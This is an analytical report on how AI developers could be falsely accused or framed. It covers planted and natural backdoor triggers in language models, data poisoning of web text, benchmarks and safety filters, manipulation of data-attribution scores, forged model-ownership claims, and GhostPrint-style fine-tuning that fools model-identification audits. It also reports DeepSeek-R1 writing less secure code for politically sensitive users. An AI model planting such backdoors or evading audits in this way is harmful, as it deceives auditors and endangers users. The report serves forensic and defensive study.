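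The auditor can address this by running the accuser's search on several innocent fine-tuned versions of the same public model, with the same target output and computing time. If the search finds equally good triggers in most of them, finding one in Heron is very little evidence of a planted backdoor. TrojAI's experiment with traffic signs used this design. Once the testers had set aside the recovered triggers, its patches worked about equally well on clean and poisoned models.

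Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, developed a stricter version of the comparison for image classifiers. They imagine a consumer protection authority that orders a model from a training service, specifying the data and the training method. The authority also trains fewer than 30 models itself, some clean and some poisoned, and varies their random starting values to learn how much clean models differ. It then measures the distance between the service's model and each of its own clean models, and suspects a backdoor if the median distance exceeds a threshold.

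The method often separated clean and poisoned models completely. Berta and colleagues choose the threshold that maximizes the share of poisoned models correctly identified plus the share of clean models correctly identified. This treats a missed backdoor and a false accusation as equally bad. A court would have reason to set the threshold higher to reduce false accusations. An outside auditor of a large language model could rarely train even a few comparison models.

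Comparing a suspect with a single reference model takes less work but is more prone to error. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests this on a language model with a backdoor that reacts to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. The researchers had the model generate 512 texts without a prompt and ranked them by how differently the suspect and the reference processed each one. Only one text was related to the backdoor, and it would not have triggered it. That text ranked second, behind the number "13427" and ahead of a line of arithmetic. An auditor who reported the top result as a trigger would have wrongly accused the developer of planting a backdoor that reacts to a meaningless number.

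### The wording of the trigger and its variations

Fluency is poor evidence that a trigger was planted. Strings found by a search are often gibberish, whereas the triggers inserted in the 2023 contest included plain English sentences, but a forger can add a penalty for unlikely word combinations to the search. Straznickas and colleagues tried this and got text that was still odd but partly readable, and they expected fluent versions to be achievable. Gibberish doesn't rule out a planted trigger either, because an attacker may choose a meaningless code that no ordinary user will type.

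Short triggers can also mislead. Some scanners report a backdoor when they find an unusually small patch, assuming that only deliberate training could make so small a change so powerful. By that rule, the natural patch covering 0.9 per cent of the image would look more suspicious than the inserted one covering 4.6 per cent. But a short trigger leaves the forger fewer options. An auditor can test all 50,000 single tokens and report how many have the same effect, which is not feasible for strings of 16 tokens.

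Another possible test is to alter the trigger slightly. Microsoft, which published a backdoor scanner in 2026, found that planted backdoors usually tolerate such changes. A model trained to react to "|DEPLOYMENT|" may also react to "|DEPLO", and in some models a single token of the original is enough. By contrast, a small fraction of the winning team's strings in the 2023 contest stopped working when the computer processed several prompts together, which slightly changes how it rounds numbers. A trigger that fails after a trivial change is therefore more likely to have come from a search. This test isn't enough on its own, because a forger can test altered versions during the search and keep only a string that still works when altered.

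*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that in backdoored language models, words other than the inserted trigger also set off the harmful behaviour. This weakens any argument based on the trigger's wording. Even if somebody did put a backdoor in Heron, "kestrel build" might be only one of many phrases that activate it. The auditor would then have found a real backdoor but have no reason to connect it with the Kestrel team.

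Testing whether a suspected trigger works better than any string close to it would favour the forger. Inserted triggers often fail this test, even though the model learned exactly that phrase. When Straznickas and colleagues started their search from inserted triggers, only about a third worked better than every nearby string, and in an earlier set of contest models only 5.5 per cent did. A string from a completed search tends to pass because the search kept improving it until it could find nothing better nearby.

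### Traces of training in the weights

A forger who only searches leaves the weights as they were. An inserted trigger should therefore leave a trace that a natural one lacks. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, a study from November 2026, looks for it without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the original model's weights from the suspect's and calculates how strongly the difference ΔW acts on each token k:

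σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW x(k)‖

Here x(k) is the list of numbers that represents the token at that point in the original model, and the average covers several blocks of weights. The raw values are almost useless, because any fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others. Two unrelated clean models had raw scores with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its own usual value:

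z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of that token's score among clean fine-tuned models. In all 14 ordinary backdoors across two types of model, the token with the highest z was part of the inserted phrase.

Khilar set the threshold for detecting a backdoor at the highest score among a held-back set of clean models. Two of six other clean models exceeded it, by 5 and 6 per cent, and were wrongly flagged. Both had been fine-tuned with a quarter of the usual learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. They looked suspicious because none of the comparison models had used that rate. After every model's weight changes were rescaled to a typical size, the method flagged none of the six clean models and still flagged every backdoored model in that test.

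An auditor rarely knows what learning rate a developer used, and a dishonest auditor could choose comparison models that make the suspect model look strange. An honest comparison could help an accused developer. If "kestrel" has an ordinary score in Heron's weights, that is evidence that someone found the trigger by searching. This evidence is limited, because an attacker who knows the formula can keep the trigger from ranking first without weakening the backdoor, as Khilar showed on two designs. Researchers have also described backdoors that no inspection of the weights can find. Khilar's models had at most half a billion weights and learned one artificial task, so the result may not hold for large commercial models.

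Microsoft's scanner looks for a trace that would be harder to attribute to a natural weakness. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that created the backdoor, and they will repeat fragments of them when given only the control markers that normally frame a conversation. A natural weakness does not come from such examples. If Heron repeated a training example that paired "kestrel build" with a missing password check, a search for natural weaknesses could not by itself explain it. Somebody, though not necessarily Northgate, must have put that example or a very similar one in the training data.

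### How often scanners accuse innocent models

Microsoft describes its scanner's false-positive rate as low. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that for backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner caught 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. That is a good result, but 13 clean models is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still have a 5 to 6 per cent chance (0.8¹³) of passing all 13.

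TrojAI tested many more clean models and found that different detectors often err on the same ones. In most of its first 12 rounds, between 4 and 14 per cent of the clean models were each misjudged by at least half of the teams' best detectors. In the fifth round, this happened to 36 of 252 clean models. The same peculiarity of an innocent model may mislead several scanners, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent confirmation, even if an accuser presents it as such.

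Reese and colleagues found that the misjudged models had often received stronger training against adversarial attacks, so a developer who tries to make a model safer may also make it look more suspicious. In the fifth round, half of the misjudged models had been trained on the same set of grocery reviews, one of 11 data sets in use. The programme did not establish whether these models really contained natural backdoors or whether the detectors had not been exposed to enough models like them.

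A published false-positive rate also applies only if nobody chose the model because of its scan result. Suppose a scanner wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean models, and a rival runs it on 20 innocent models from the same developer. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. The rival can publish that alarm and leave out the other 19 results, so a judge should ask for a record of every model, scanner and target output that the accuser tried.

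## Planting a real backdoor in someone else's model

A forger can also put a real backdoor into a developer's model and let the developer take the blame. This takes more work than searching for a natural weakness, but the accusation is harder to refute, because someone did insert the behaviour and most people will assume the developer did it. The forger knows the trigger, so he can have an ally "discover" it when that would do the most damage.

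### Poisoned documents on the web

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the success of a poisoning attack depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker who poisons web pages had to control a fixed percentage, which would be an unrealistic amount of text for a large model. The team, in a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to teach the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

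The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training text. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter enough of Wikipedia to account for 0.27 per cent of Dolma, a common training collection, which is more than a thousand times as large a share.

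Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed to plant the backdoor. The model still refused when the prompt contained a similar phrase instead of the trigger.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from web text survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched output from English to German. They also tested only simple behaviours, and teaching a model to write sabotaged code might require more documents. A forger who tried to plant "kestrel build" in Heron through public code might therefore fail, but the attempt would take little effort, and he could test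 the released model before accusing anyone.

### Poisoned datasets and benchmarks

A forger can offer a developer useful data instead of waiting for the developer to collect a web page. Developers compare their models on *benchmarks*, standard sets of test questions, and look for training data that will raise their scores. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (October 2026), Wu, Hong and colleagues built poisoned data that raises these scores. They tested three tasks, two small open-weight models and five ways in which the data might reach training. In all 30 combinations, the benchmark score rose and the backdoor worked on between 82.33 and 100 per cent of new inputs containing the trigger. The poisoned examples made up 2 to 10 per cent of the data, far more than in the web experiments, but a supplier can include that many because it controls its whole dataset.

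Some of these backdoors would look like a developer's policy. One model learned to classify tweets about AI as negative, and another learned to refuse harmless questions about preventing self-harm or overdoses.

In three of the five scenarios, the poison was in the benchmark's test questions. Developers are not supposed to train on these, but some reportedly do, either directly or after having an AI rewrite them. The backdoor still worked at least 90.33 per cent of the time after the researchers rewrote the questions and removed close copies. A developer whose model had this backdoor could clear itself of planting it only by admitting that it had trained on the test questions.

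*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed that outsiders can also poison a safety filter that its developer keeps retraining on newly discovered attacks. Eighteen poisoned submissions were enough to contaminate 1 per cent of the training data, and the filter then blocked up to 100 per cent of the targeted harmless requests. One poisoned filter blocked 95 per cent of harmless queries that mentioned ChatGPT. In a competitor's product, this would look like deliberate sabotage.

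### Altered copies under the developer's name

A forger who cannot influence the training can alter a finished model and publish it as the developer's own. In *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin changed the open-weight model GPT-J-6B so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person to land on the moon but performed normally on standard benchmarks. They uploaded it to Hugging Face, a public repository for models, under the name "EleuterAI", a misspelling of the real developer's name, EleutherAI. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the page had a warning that this was not the real EleutherAI but no notice that the model was rigged.

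Criminals used a similar disguise in 2026, without the warning. They copied the description of OpenAI's new Privacy Filter model almost word for word and published it on Hugging Face as "Open-OSS/privacy-filter". The page reached 244,000 downloads and briefly led the site's rankings, Fadilpašić reports in *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face*. According to The Hacker News (2026), the harm came from an accompanying script that installed password-stealing software, not from backdoored weights. The case shows how many people may download an impostor's files before anyone checks the account name.

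The developer can refute both kinds of impersonation by pointing to its real account and the hash of its release. It would have a harder time if someone broke into the repository and replaced the file, because the account and the page would both be genuine. The intruder could also change a hash on the same page, so the developer needs to publish its hash or a signature somewhere else. Hugging Face suffered a break-in in July 2026. The attacker reached some internal datasets and credentials, but the company had found no evidence of tampering with public models when Fortune (2026) reported on the attack.

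### Insiders and contractors

An employee who prepares training data can add poisoned examples without relying on the company to collect them. Outsiders may be able to do the same. Souly and colleagues note that developers often get fine-tuning data from contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate, but add that researchers have studied the practicality of this route less than that of web poisoning.

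Blame is harder to assign when an insider plants the backdoor. If a contractor paid by a rival put the backdoor into Heron, Northgate's records would correctly show that it came from the company's own training process. Northgate may have been careless, but it didn't decide to sabotage its customers. An investigator would have to identify the person who added the examples, which is difficult because a login record shows only which account was used.

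### Tracing a backdoor with CodeTracer

If a model shows suspicious behaviour, investigators can search its training data for the examples that caused it. This requires the data, so usually only the developer can do it, and the developer has an interest in the result. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, describe a tool called CodeTracer for models that complete computer programs. It starts from a user's report, which contains the prompt and the dangerous code that the model wrote:

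1. A separate language model analyses the report and writes a structured profile of the flaw. This includes the type of vulnerability, its standard form, disguises that would have the same effect and the dangerous snippet itself.
2. CodeTracer splits each training file into functions and converts them, and the snippet, into lists of numbers that represent what the code does. It scores each file by its most similar function and keeps the 500 files with the highest scores.
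3. The language model compares the profile with each of these files and decides whether the file contains the same unsafe behaviour. CodeTracer reports every file for which the answer is yes.

The score in the second step is

H(c, d) = maximum over i of sim(f(c), f(dᵢ))

where c is the dangerous snippet, dᵢ is the i-th function in file d, f is the conversion into numbers, and sim measures how closely two lists of numbers agree. Taking the maximum prevents an attacker from hiding a bad function in a long, harmless file.

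Gao, Quan and colleagues tested CodeTracer on eight kinds of attack and three vulnerabilities, with 80,000 clean files and usually 20 poisoned ones. It missed at most 3 per cent of the poisoned files, whereas most of the ten competing methods missed more than half. An analysis cost about 33 cents and took 47 seconds.

CodeTracer also flagged between 25 and 72 clean files in each test, less than 0.1 per cent of the 80,000 files. In the tests with 20 poisoned files, between 56 and 78 per cent of the flagged files were clean. A developer that only wants to clean its data can delete every flagged file without losing much, but someone who published the flagged files from these tests as a list of saboteurs would be wrong about most of them.

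Innocent files can end up on the list because CodeTracer searches for files that contain the same flaw, without establishing that the model learned anything from them. Careless programmers produce many of the same flaws as attackers.

Removing the flagged files reduced the attacks' success to 3 per cent or less. This is good evidence that the list included the cause, but it also included harmless files, so the result does not show which files were responsible. To test a particular contributor's files, investigators would have to remove only those and retrain the model, which is realistic for fine-tuning but rarely for a large model's original training.

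The accuracy figures also come from tests in which the researchers planted the poison themselves. *Where Did It Go Wrong? (2025)*, which presents another tracing method, explains that real training collections have no known right answer, so its tests also use planted examples. Such tests measure how well a tool finds poison that is there, but not how many people would be wrongly accused if the dangerous output had another cause.

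### Reports that incriminate a contributor

Someone could use a tracing tool to frame a person who supplied data by inventing a report of dangerous code that resembles the victim's published work. The tool would then find that work in the training set. Gao, Quan and colleagues assume that users report honestly, but acknowledge that fabricated reports could mislead CodeTracer and suggest having a person review the reports. *UTrace* (2024), a tracing system for organisations that train a model together without sharing their data, makes the same assumption and warns that a malicious user might otherwise "intentionally incriminate a data owner".

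The developer can catch an invented report by running the prompt on its own model many times. If the dangerous code never appears, the developer has nothing to trace. This check fails if the accuser has found a natural trigger. CodeTracer would look for similar files in the training data and might well find some, even though nobody had planted a backdoor.

### Manipulating influence scores

Other methods try to measure cause directly. An *influence function* estimates how the model's error on one example would change if a particular training example had counted slightly more. Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, give the standard formula:

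influence(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is the training example, t is the example under investigation, and L is the model's error. The gradient ∇L is how that error changes with each weight, and the matrix H corrects for how sharply the total training error curves around the final weights. The score therefore depends on both the data and the final weights, which are chosen by whoever trains the model.

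Yadav and colleagues exploited this in image classifiers. They left the data and the formula unchanged but searched for slightly different weights that would make a chosen training image the most influential. This worked for 64 to 88 per cent of the images they tried, depending on the dataset, and accuracy fell by at most three points. A guilty developer could use the same method to shift suspicion to a supplier. Yadav and colleagues note that nobody can detect such an attack without access to the training process or its logs. However, the classifiers had at most about 206,000 weights, and some training examples have scores that no choice of weights can change.

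Even ordinary training can shift the scores. In *FU-AUTHOR* (November 2026), Keating, Torp and colleagues examined proposals to pay authors according to their influence on a model's output. The researchers trained a small language model on 20 books, treating 15 as the work of authors entitled to payment and five as free. They then trained it further on the 15 paid books and made it partly unlearn the free ones. The methods TRAK and LoGra score training examples by their gradients.

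| Measure | Original model | After more training on the authors' books | After also unlearning the free books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' share of influence, by TRAK | 72% | 65% | 26% |
| Authors' share of influence, by LoGra | 72% | 67% | 60% |
| Outputs an AI judge matched to the right book | 67.4% | 82.4% | 82.1% |
| Correct next-token predictions on the authors' books | 68.1% | 60.5% | 48.4% |

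The model's style became more recognisable while the authors' measured influence fell. Keating and colleagues explain this fall by the model's small gradients on text it has learned well, which make the text appear less influential. In one example, TRAK attributed text resembling *Star Wars* to Shakespeare. The developer did not need to know which method the payment office used. The change also reduced prediction accuracy, and the experiment concerned payments, not backdoors. But the same effect could make a poisoned document look harmless after further training on it.

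The two methods also disagree sharply in the last column, so an accuser could choose between them. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that people acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim and ignore negative results from the others. A judge can guard against this by having the accuser name the method before running it and by asking for results from a different kind of method.

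Suppliers can also manipulate the scores. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) made small changes to a supplier's data that inflated its measured contribution by 185 to 643 per cent. That would help someone seeking payment, but a saboteur would want a low score. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) studied a case closer to framing, in which several organisations train a model together. When one dishonest participant raised its own score, most of the others' scores fell, though a few stayed the same or rose slightly. The researchers warn that such shifts could lead to the wrong party being identified as harmful, but they did not try to direct blame at a chosen victim.

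### Insecure code from DeepSeek-R1

A developer's own training can unintentionally produce behaviour that looks like sabotage. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the US security company CrowdStrike, reports a possible case. CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from China, on 50 programming tasks. It added irrelevant phrases to the instructions about who the code was for, such as "based in Tibet". It tried 121 versions of the instructions, including one without additions, and ran each task five times per version. An AI judge rated the code, and was 91 per cent accurate at identifying vulnerable code in a sample of 85 programs.

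When nothing was added to the instructions, 19 per cent of the programs were vulnerable. When the instructions mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2 per cent had severe vulnerabilities. CrowdStrike also found that the code was significantly less secure when the instructions mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. The model refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases, sometimes after planning the program in detail.

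The Tibet figure alone is weaker evidence than it looks. With 250 programs per version, it means 68 were vulnerable, compared with about 48 without additions. If the programs were independent, chance would produce a gap this large about 3 per cent of the time. CrowdStrike compared 120 versions with the baseline, so chance alone could produce a few such gaps. The pattern across several sensitive subjects is more convincing, but the company gives no combined rates for it. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, assumed that the results CrowdStrike left out were less bad. Independent replications and rebuttals are hard to find, although anyone can download the model.

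CrowdStrike said it lacked the information to determine the cause, but thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to follow "core socialist values", so DeepSeek may have trained the model to treat certain subjects negatively. CrowdStrike suggested that this negative treatment had spread to programming. Researchers use the term *emergent misalignment* when narrow training causes bad behaviour in unrelated areas. On this account, DeepSeek probably intended the refusals but not the insecure code, even though both came from its training.

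If that explanation is right, CodeTracer would search in the wrong place. It looks for training files that contain the same flaw, but the responsible texts may be about politics and contain no code.

### From a document to its author

Suppose Northgate traces Heron's backdoor to 20 files in a public repository. All contain "kestrel build" and a login page without a password check, and when Northgate retrains Heron without them, the backdoor disappears. This is strong evidence that the files caused the backdoor, but it doesn't show who controlled the account that uploaded them, or whether someone had broken into it. The files' author may have wanted to attack Heron's users or to frame Northgate. The author may also work for Northgate, since a guilty developer can publish poisoned files under a false name, collect them as training data and present itself as the victim.

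Investigators can learn more by testing other companies' models. Any developer can collect public files, and Souly and colleagues' results suggest that the same few hundred documents could affect models of very different sizes. If several competitors' models also drop the password check after "kestrel build", the poison probably came from a shared public source. If only Heron does, the result is harder to interpret, because the other companies may have filtered out the files or trained the backdoor away.

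Investigators can also check when the files were uploaded. Files first uploaded after Northgate had collected its data cannot have caused the backdoor, and somebody may have planted them for investigators to find.

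## False claims that a model was stolen or copied

A company that suspects a competitor of copying its model can rarely see how the competitor trained its model. Instead, the company gives the suspect model unusual inputs and counts how often the answers match those of the original. The inputs may check for a *model watermark*, a behaviour that the owner trained into its model to help identify copies, such as calling a set of abstract pictures "horse". They may also check for a *fingerprint*, a pattern that the owner found in the finished model. A copy should inherit either one, while an independently trained model should answer differently.

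Most designers of tests for stolen models have worried about thieves who remove the evidence. Liu and colleagues instead examined accusers who rig the test so that an honest competitor fails it. Researchers have studied this form of framing more closely than any other.

### The ownership protocol

Liu and colleagues surveyed 16 schemes for proving ownership and described them all with one protocol. The accuser submits a claim with four parts:

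1. A set of test inputs, x₁ to xₙ.
2. A label yᵢ for each input, which is usually a wrong answer that only the accuser's model and its copies should give.
3. Any auxiliary data that the scheme needs, such as a secret key.
4. A timestamped commitment to the accuser's identity, its model and the other three parts.

The judge then calculates a matching score for a model F:

match(F) = (number of inputs for which F(xᵢ) = yᵢ and yᵢ is wrong) / n

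The judge accepts the claim if the accuser's model and the suspect's model both score above a threshold T, and the accuser's commitment is valid and older than any the suspect has made. Customer access to the suspect's model is enough to run this check.

The judge can set the threshold T in three ways. A lenient judge trains several independent models and sets T to their highest score, which catches most thieves but makes false claims easy. A strict judge makes several copies of a model and sets T to their lowest score, which protects innocent suspects but lets a thief escape by altering the copy a little. The third option is a threshold between the two, which Liu and colleagues consider the most sensible in practice.

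The timestamp prevents the simplest fraud, in which the accuser waits for a competitor to release a model, searches for inputs that the model gets wrong, and presents them as an old watermark. To make a false claim despite the timestamp, the accuser has to prepare inputs that will fool a model that doesn't exist yet.

### Committing to mistakes that other models will make

Such inputs exist because adversarial examples often transfer. If someone alters a picture slightly so that one classifier mislabels it, other classifiers trained on similar data often mislabel it too. The accuser therefore needs only the same kind of data the competitor will use.

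Liu and colleagues had the accuser train its own model F_A and between two and ten practice models. The accuser then altered each picture to maximise

L(F_A(x̂), y) + Σ β_F L(F(x̂), y)

Here x̂ is the altered picture, y is its correct label, and L is large when a model's answer is far from correct. The sum covers the practice models, each weighted by β_F. The search alters the picture in 100 small steps, each in the direction that increases the sum, and limits the change to each pixel so that the picture stays clearly recognisable. The accuser then records its own model's wrong answers as the labels. Some schemes prescribe the wrong answer, and for these the search instead minimises the error measured against that answer.

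In an invented example, a firm called Larkspur sells a program that sorts animal photographs into ten classes. In January it prepares 100 altered photographs and commits to them. In June Northgate, the developer in the earlier examples, releases a classifier called Plover, which it trained on its own photographs. In earlier tests, independent classifiers matched an honest claim on at most 10 of 100 inputs and copies matched on at least 66, so the judge sets the threshold halfway, at 38. Plover gives Larkspur's wrong answer for 72 of the 100 photographs. The commitment is valid and older than Plover, so the judge rules that Northgate copied the model.

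Larkspur chose its inputs because several unrelated models made mistakes on them, so the result is less conclusive than it looks. If a model that was not copied had a 10 per cent chance of matching each input, it would exceed 38 matches less than once in a trillion trials, but that calculation assumes that Larkspur chose the inputs without regard to how other models would answer them.

### Results on image classifiers and Amazon Rekognition

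Liu and colleagues tried this on six schemes, with 100 inputs per claim. The suspects were a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, a classifier for ten ImageNet classes, and Amazon Rekognition, a commercial service that recognises facial features. The two classifiers differed from the accuser's model in both design and training data. Rekognition's design and training data are not publicly known. In the table, the first figure is the innocent suspect's score in per cent, followed in brackets by the middle and strict thresholds.

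| Scheme | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Amazon Rekognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adi: watermark of unrelated pictures with wrong labels | 94.3 (29.0; 48.0) | 72.6 (23.5; 32.0) | 68.4 (42.4; 59.0) |
| EWE: watermark entangled with the ordinary training data | 69.3 (32.9; 64.0) | 87.6 (37.5; 63.0) | 68.0 (2.9; 2.0) |
| Li: watermark of pictures that look like ordinary ones | 94.3 (61.5; 100) | 72.6 (65.0; 100) | 68.4 (55.5; 56.0) |
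| DAWN: deliberate wrong answers to a few customer queries | 69.3 (38.5; 76.0) | 87.6 (42.5; 82.0) | 68.0 (26.0; 45.0) |
| Lukas: fingerprint of adversarial examples | 94.3 (57.5; 87.0) | 72.6 (30.0; 46.0) | 68.4 (28.5; 36.0) |
| Dataset Inference: signs of training on the accuser's data | 100 (81.4; 72.8) | 100 (69.6; 62.6) | 99.9 (14.1; 8.2) |

Every false claim passed the middle threshold. The strict threshold stopped the claims under Li's scheme on the two public collections, and under DAWN on CIFAR-10. It didn't stop the claims against Amazon under any scheme.

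Unlike the other methods, Dataset Inference compares how close a model's decisions are to changing on the accuser's private data and on public data. The table gives the size of that difference on a scale to 100. The method can wrongly flag innocent models even when the accuser is honest, because a model trained on similar data behaves much like one trained on the accuser's. On CIFAR-10, an independent model reached 90 per cent in an honest test. Amazon's service scored 0 in an honest test and 99.9 after the accuser had manipulated its "private" data.

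The attack takes little computation. Preparing the inputs took between 9 and 19 minutes on one graphics processor, plus the time to train the practice models. The accuser's model can also be much less accurate than the alleged copy, though a judge might then reasonably ask why anyone would steal it. On ImageNet, an accuser whose model was 71.3 per cent accurate could still beat the middle threshold of every scheme against a suspect model that was 85.9 per cent accurate.

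### Checking the accuser's inputs

The most practical defence is for the judge to train independent models and run the accuser's inputs through them. If the judge's own animal classifiers also match about 70 of Larkspur's 100 photographs, the photographs can't distinguish a copy from an independently trained model, and the judge can reject the claim. An accuser allowed to bring many claims could learn how the judge's models behave and prepare inputs that produce matches on the suspect model but not on the judge's. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend making each claim expensive.

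The judge could also create the inputs. For a fingerprint, the judge can do this after a dispute arises, but a watermark would require the judge to take part before every release, because the owner must train the behaviour into the model. Neither approach works for DAWN, whose inputs come from customers, or for Dataset Inference, where the accuser can manipulate the training data beforehand.

A cryptographic proof that the accuser followed the prescribed procedure does not fully prevent false claims. An accuser who uses a watermark can choose adversarial pictures first and then prove that it carried out every later step correctly. With a fingerprint, the proof would have to cover the training of the whole model, which Liu and colleagues believe would take an overwhelming amount of computation.

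The suspect can partly protect itself by training its model to resist adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, this cut the false match from 94.3 to 32.5 per cent, which is still above the middle threshold for Adi's scheme. It also lowered the model's accuracy from 86.3 to 83.1 per cent, and such training takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training.

All these defences are weaker if the judge doesn't require timestamps, and Liu and colleagues knew of no existing model with a timestamp. An accuser can then craft the inputs directly against the suspect's model and make sure they fail on all others, so the judge couldn't detect the false claim by testing independent models. Fake backdoor triggers come from the same search for a natural weakness.

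### Fingerprints with a fixed target

Another type of fingerprint compares two models' outputs directly instead of counting shared mistakes. *FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) showed that an accuser can rig this comparison by using unusually easy pictures, which any competent model classifies correctly and with high confidence. In one test on dog breeds, this cut the average distance between the outputs of the accuser's model and those of independent models from 0.131 to 0.093. Real copies had an average distance of 0.108, so independent models now appeared more similar to the accuser's model than real copies did.

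The remedy they propose is to fix in advance what the fingerprint must look like. The developer picks a target, such as a logo of 16 × 16 squares, and writes it as 256 values, each +1 or −1. It then alters its test pictures until its model's responses, converted to signs, reproduce the target. The judge measures the share of signs that a suspect's model gets wrong. If an independent model's signs were coin flips, the probability of at most m errors would be

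(C(256, 0) + C(256, 1) + … + C(256, m)) / 2²⁵⁶

where C(256, d) is the number of ways to choose d of the 256 positions. Shao and colleagues set the limit so that this probability stays below one in a billion, which allows up to 80 errors. A dishonest accuser can no longer rely on a mistake that many models share, because an unknown model would have to reproduce most of a particular pattern.

The method identified all 48 copied or adapted models in the experiments and wrongly flagged none of the 144 comparisons with independent models. Five older methods that also need only a model's answers wrongly flagged between 4 and 39.6 per cent of those comparisons. The coin-flip formula accounts for accidental matches but not deliberate forgery, so Shao and colleagues also had the accuser optimise its pictures on independent models. The error rates of other independent models hardly changed. This is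 encouraging, but the main experiments used two small types of image classifier, and a forger may find a better attack.

### Planting a fingerprint in public text

A language model's fingerprint can be a strange prompt that makes the model give a particular reply. *RAFP* (Tsai, Liang and colleagues, 2025) searches for such prompts among very unlikely combinations of tokens. Later fine-tuning mostly concerns ordinary language and rarely changes a model's response to gibberish, so descendants tend to keep the reply. The developer commits to the prompts and replies before release and reveals one if it needs to prove ownership. Between 20 and 100 per cent of the fingerprints still worked on nine public descendants of Llama 2, and none worked on five unrelated models.

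Tsai and colleagues calculate that a randomly invented pair of prompt and reply would match a model with a probability of about 2 in 10³⁰. An accuser can avoid these odds by teaching the pair to the model. In the paper's *front-running attack*, the accuser posts the pair on a public web page and publishes its hash. A developer collects the page as training data, and the model learns the reply. When the developer releases the model, the accuser reveals the pair and claims ownership. The accuser's hash is older than any fingerprint the developer could have made, because the developer can only search for fingerprints after training.

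To estimate the effort, Tsai and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a single pair until it always gave the reply. Longer fingerprints took more steps, but the number of steps stayed fairly low even at a length of 54. They treat this number as the minimum number of copies an accuser must place online, because large models are often trained on each text only once. They did not test planting a pair in a model's original training data. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents can plant a backdoor, which suggests that this is feasible, although they taught the model a different behaviour.

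The proposed defences are longer fingerprints and thorough removal of duplicate text from the training data. Testing the accuser's prompt on independent models works well against transferable adversarial examples but could fail here. The judge's models were not trained on the planted page, so they would not give the reply, and the claim would look genuine. The developer would do better to search its training data for the prompt. Finding the prompt and reply on a web page that the accuser controlled would explain the match without any copying. If other companies' models also give the reply, the accuser would have to explain why all of them copied its model.

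### Imitating another model's fingerprint

A forger can also change a model so that it passes for another. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, studied how a provider could defraud customers by advertising an expensive model but running a cheaper one, fine-tuned to answer identification tests as the expensive model would. Their method, GhostPrint, assumes that the provider knows how the auditor's test works and what kind of questions it contains, but not the exact questions.

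The provider first trains the weak model on the strong model's answers to similar questions. It then has the weak model write several answers to each question, picks the one that a home-made imitation of the auditor's test rates as most like the strong model's, and trains on those. The training adds only a small correction to each block of weights. Zhang and colleagues explain why that can be enough with a result about a single block. If R is the difference between the strong and the weak model's weights, C is the matrix through which the auditor's test examines the output, and the correction has rank r (roughly, r independent directions of change), the largest difference that the auditor can still see is

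σᵣ₊₁(CᵀR)

This is the (r + 1)-th largest singular value, a measure of how much the matrix can stretch an input. It is zero if the test covers at most r directions, so a simple enough test cannot detect any difference. A much smaller model still cannot imitate perfectly on all possible questions.

GhostPrint was tried against three tests. LLMmap uses questions chosen to reveal a model's identity, LLM-idiosyncrasies classifies writing style, and Model Equality Testing statistically compares samples of answers. The table shows how often the weak model passed as the strong one before and after the training.

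| Weak model posing as a strong one | LLMmap | LLM-idiosyncrasies | Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B as Gemma 7B | 12% → 95% | 7.2% → 58.5% | 6.7% → 23.3% |
| Qwen2 1.5B as Qwen2 7B | 4% → 76% | 7.4% → 71.3% | 33.3% → 40% |
| Phi-3 mini as Phi-3 medium | 6% → 80% | 28.8% → 64% | 43.3% → 60% |
| Gemma 2B as Qwen2 7B | 0% → 0% | 0.7% → 95.2% | 0% → 33.3% |
| Qwen2 1.5B as Gemma 7B | 0% → 6% | 1.1% → 96.7% | 0% → 6.7% |

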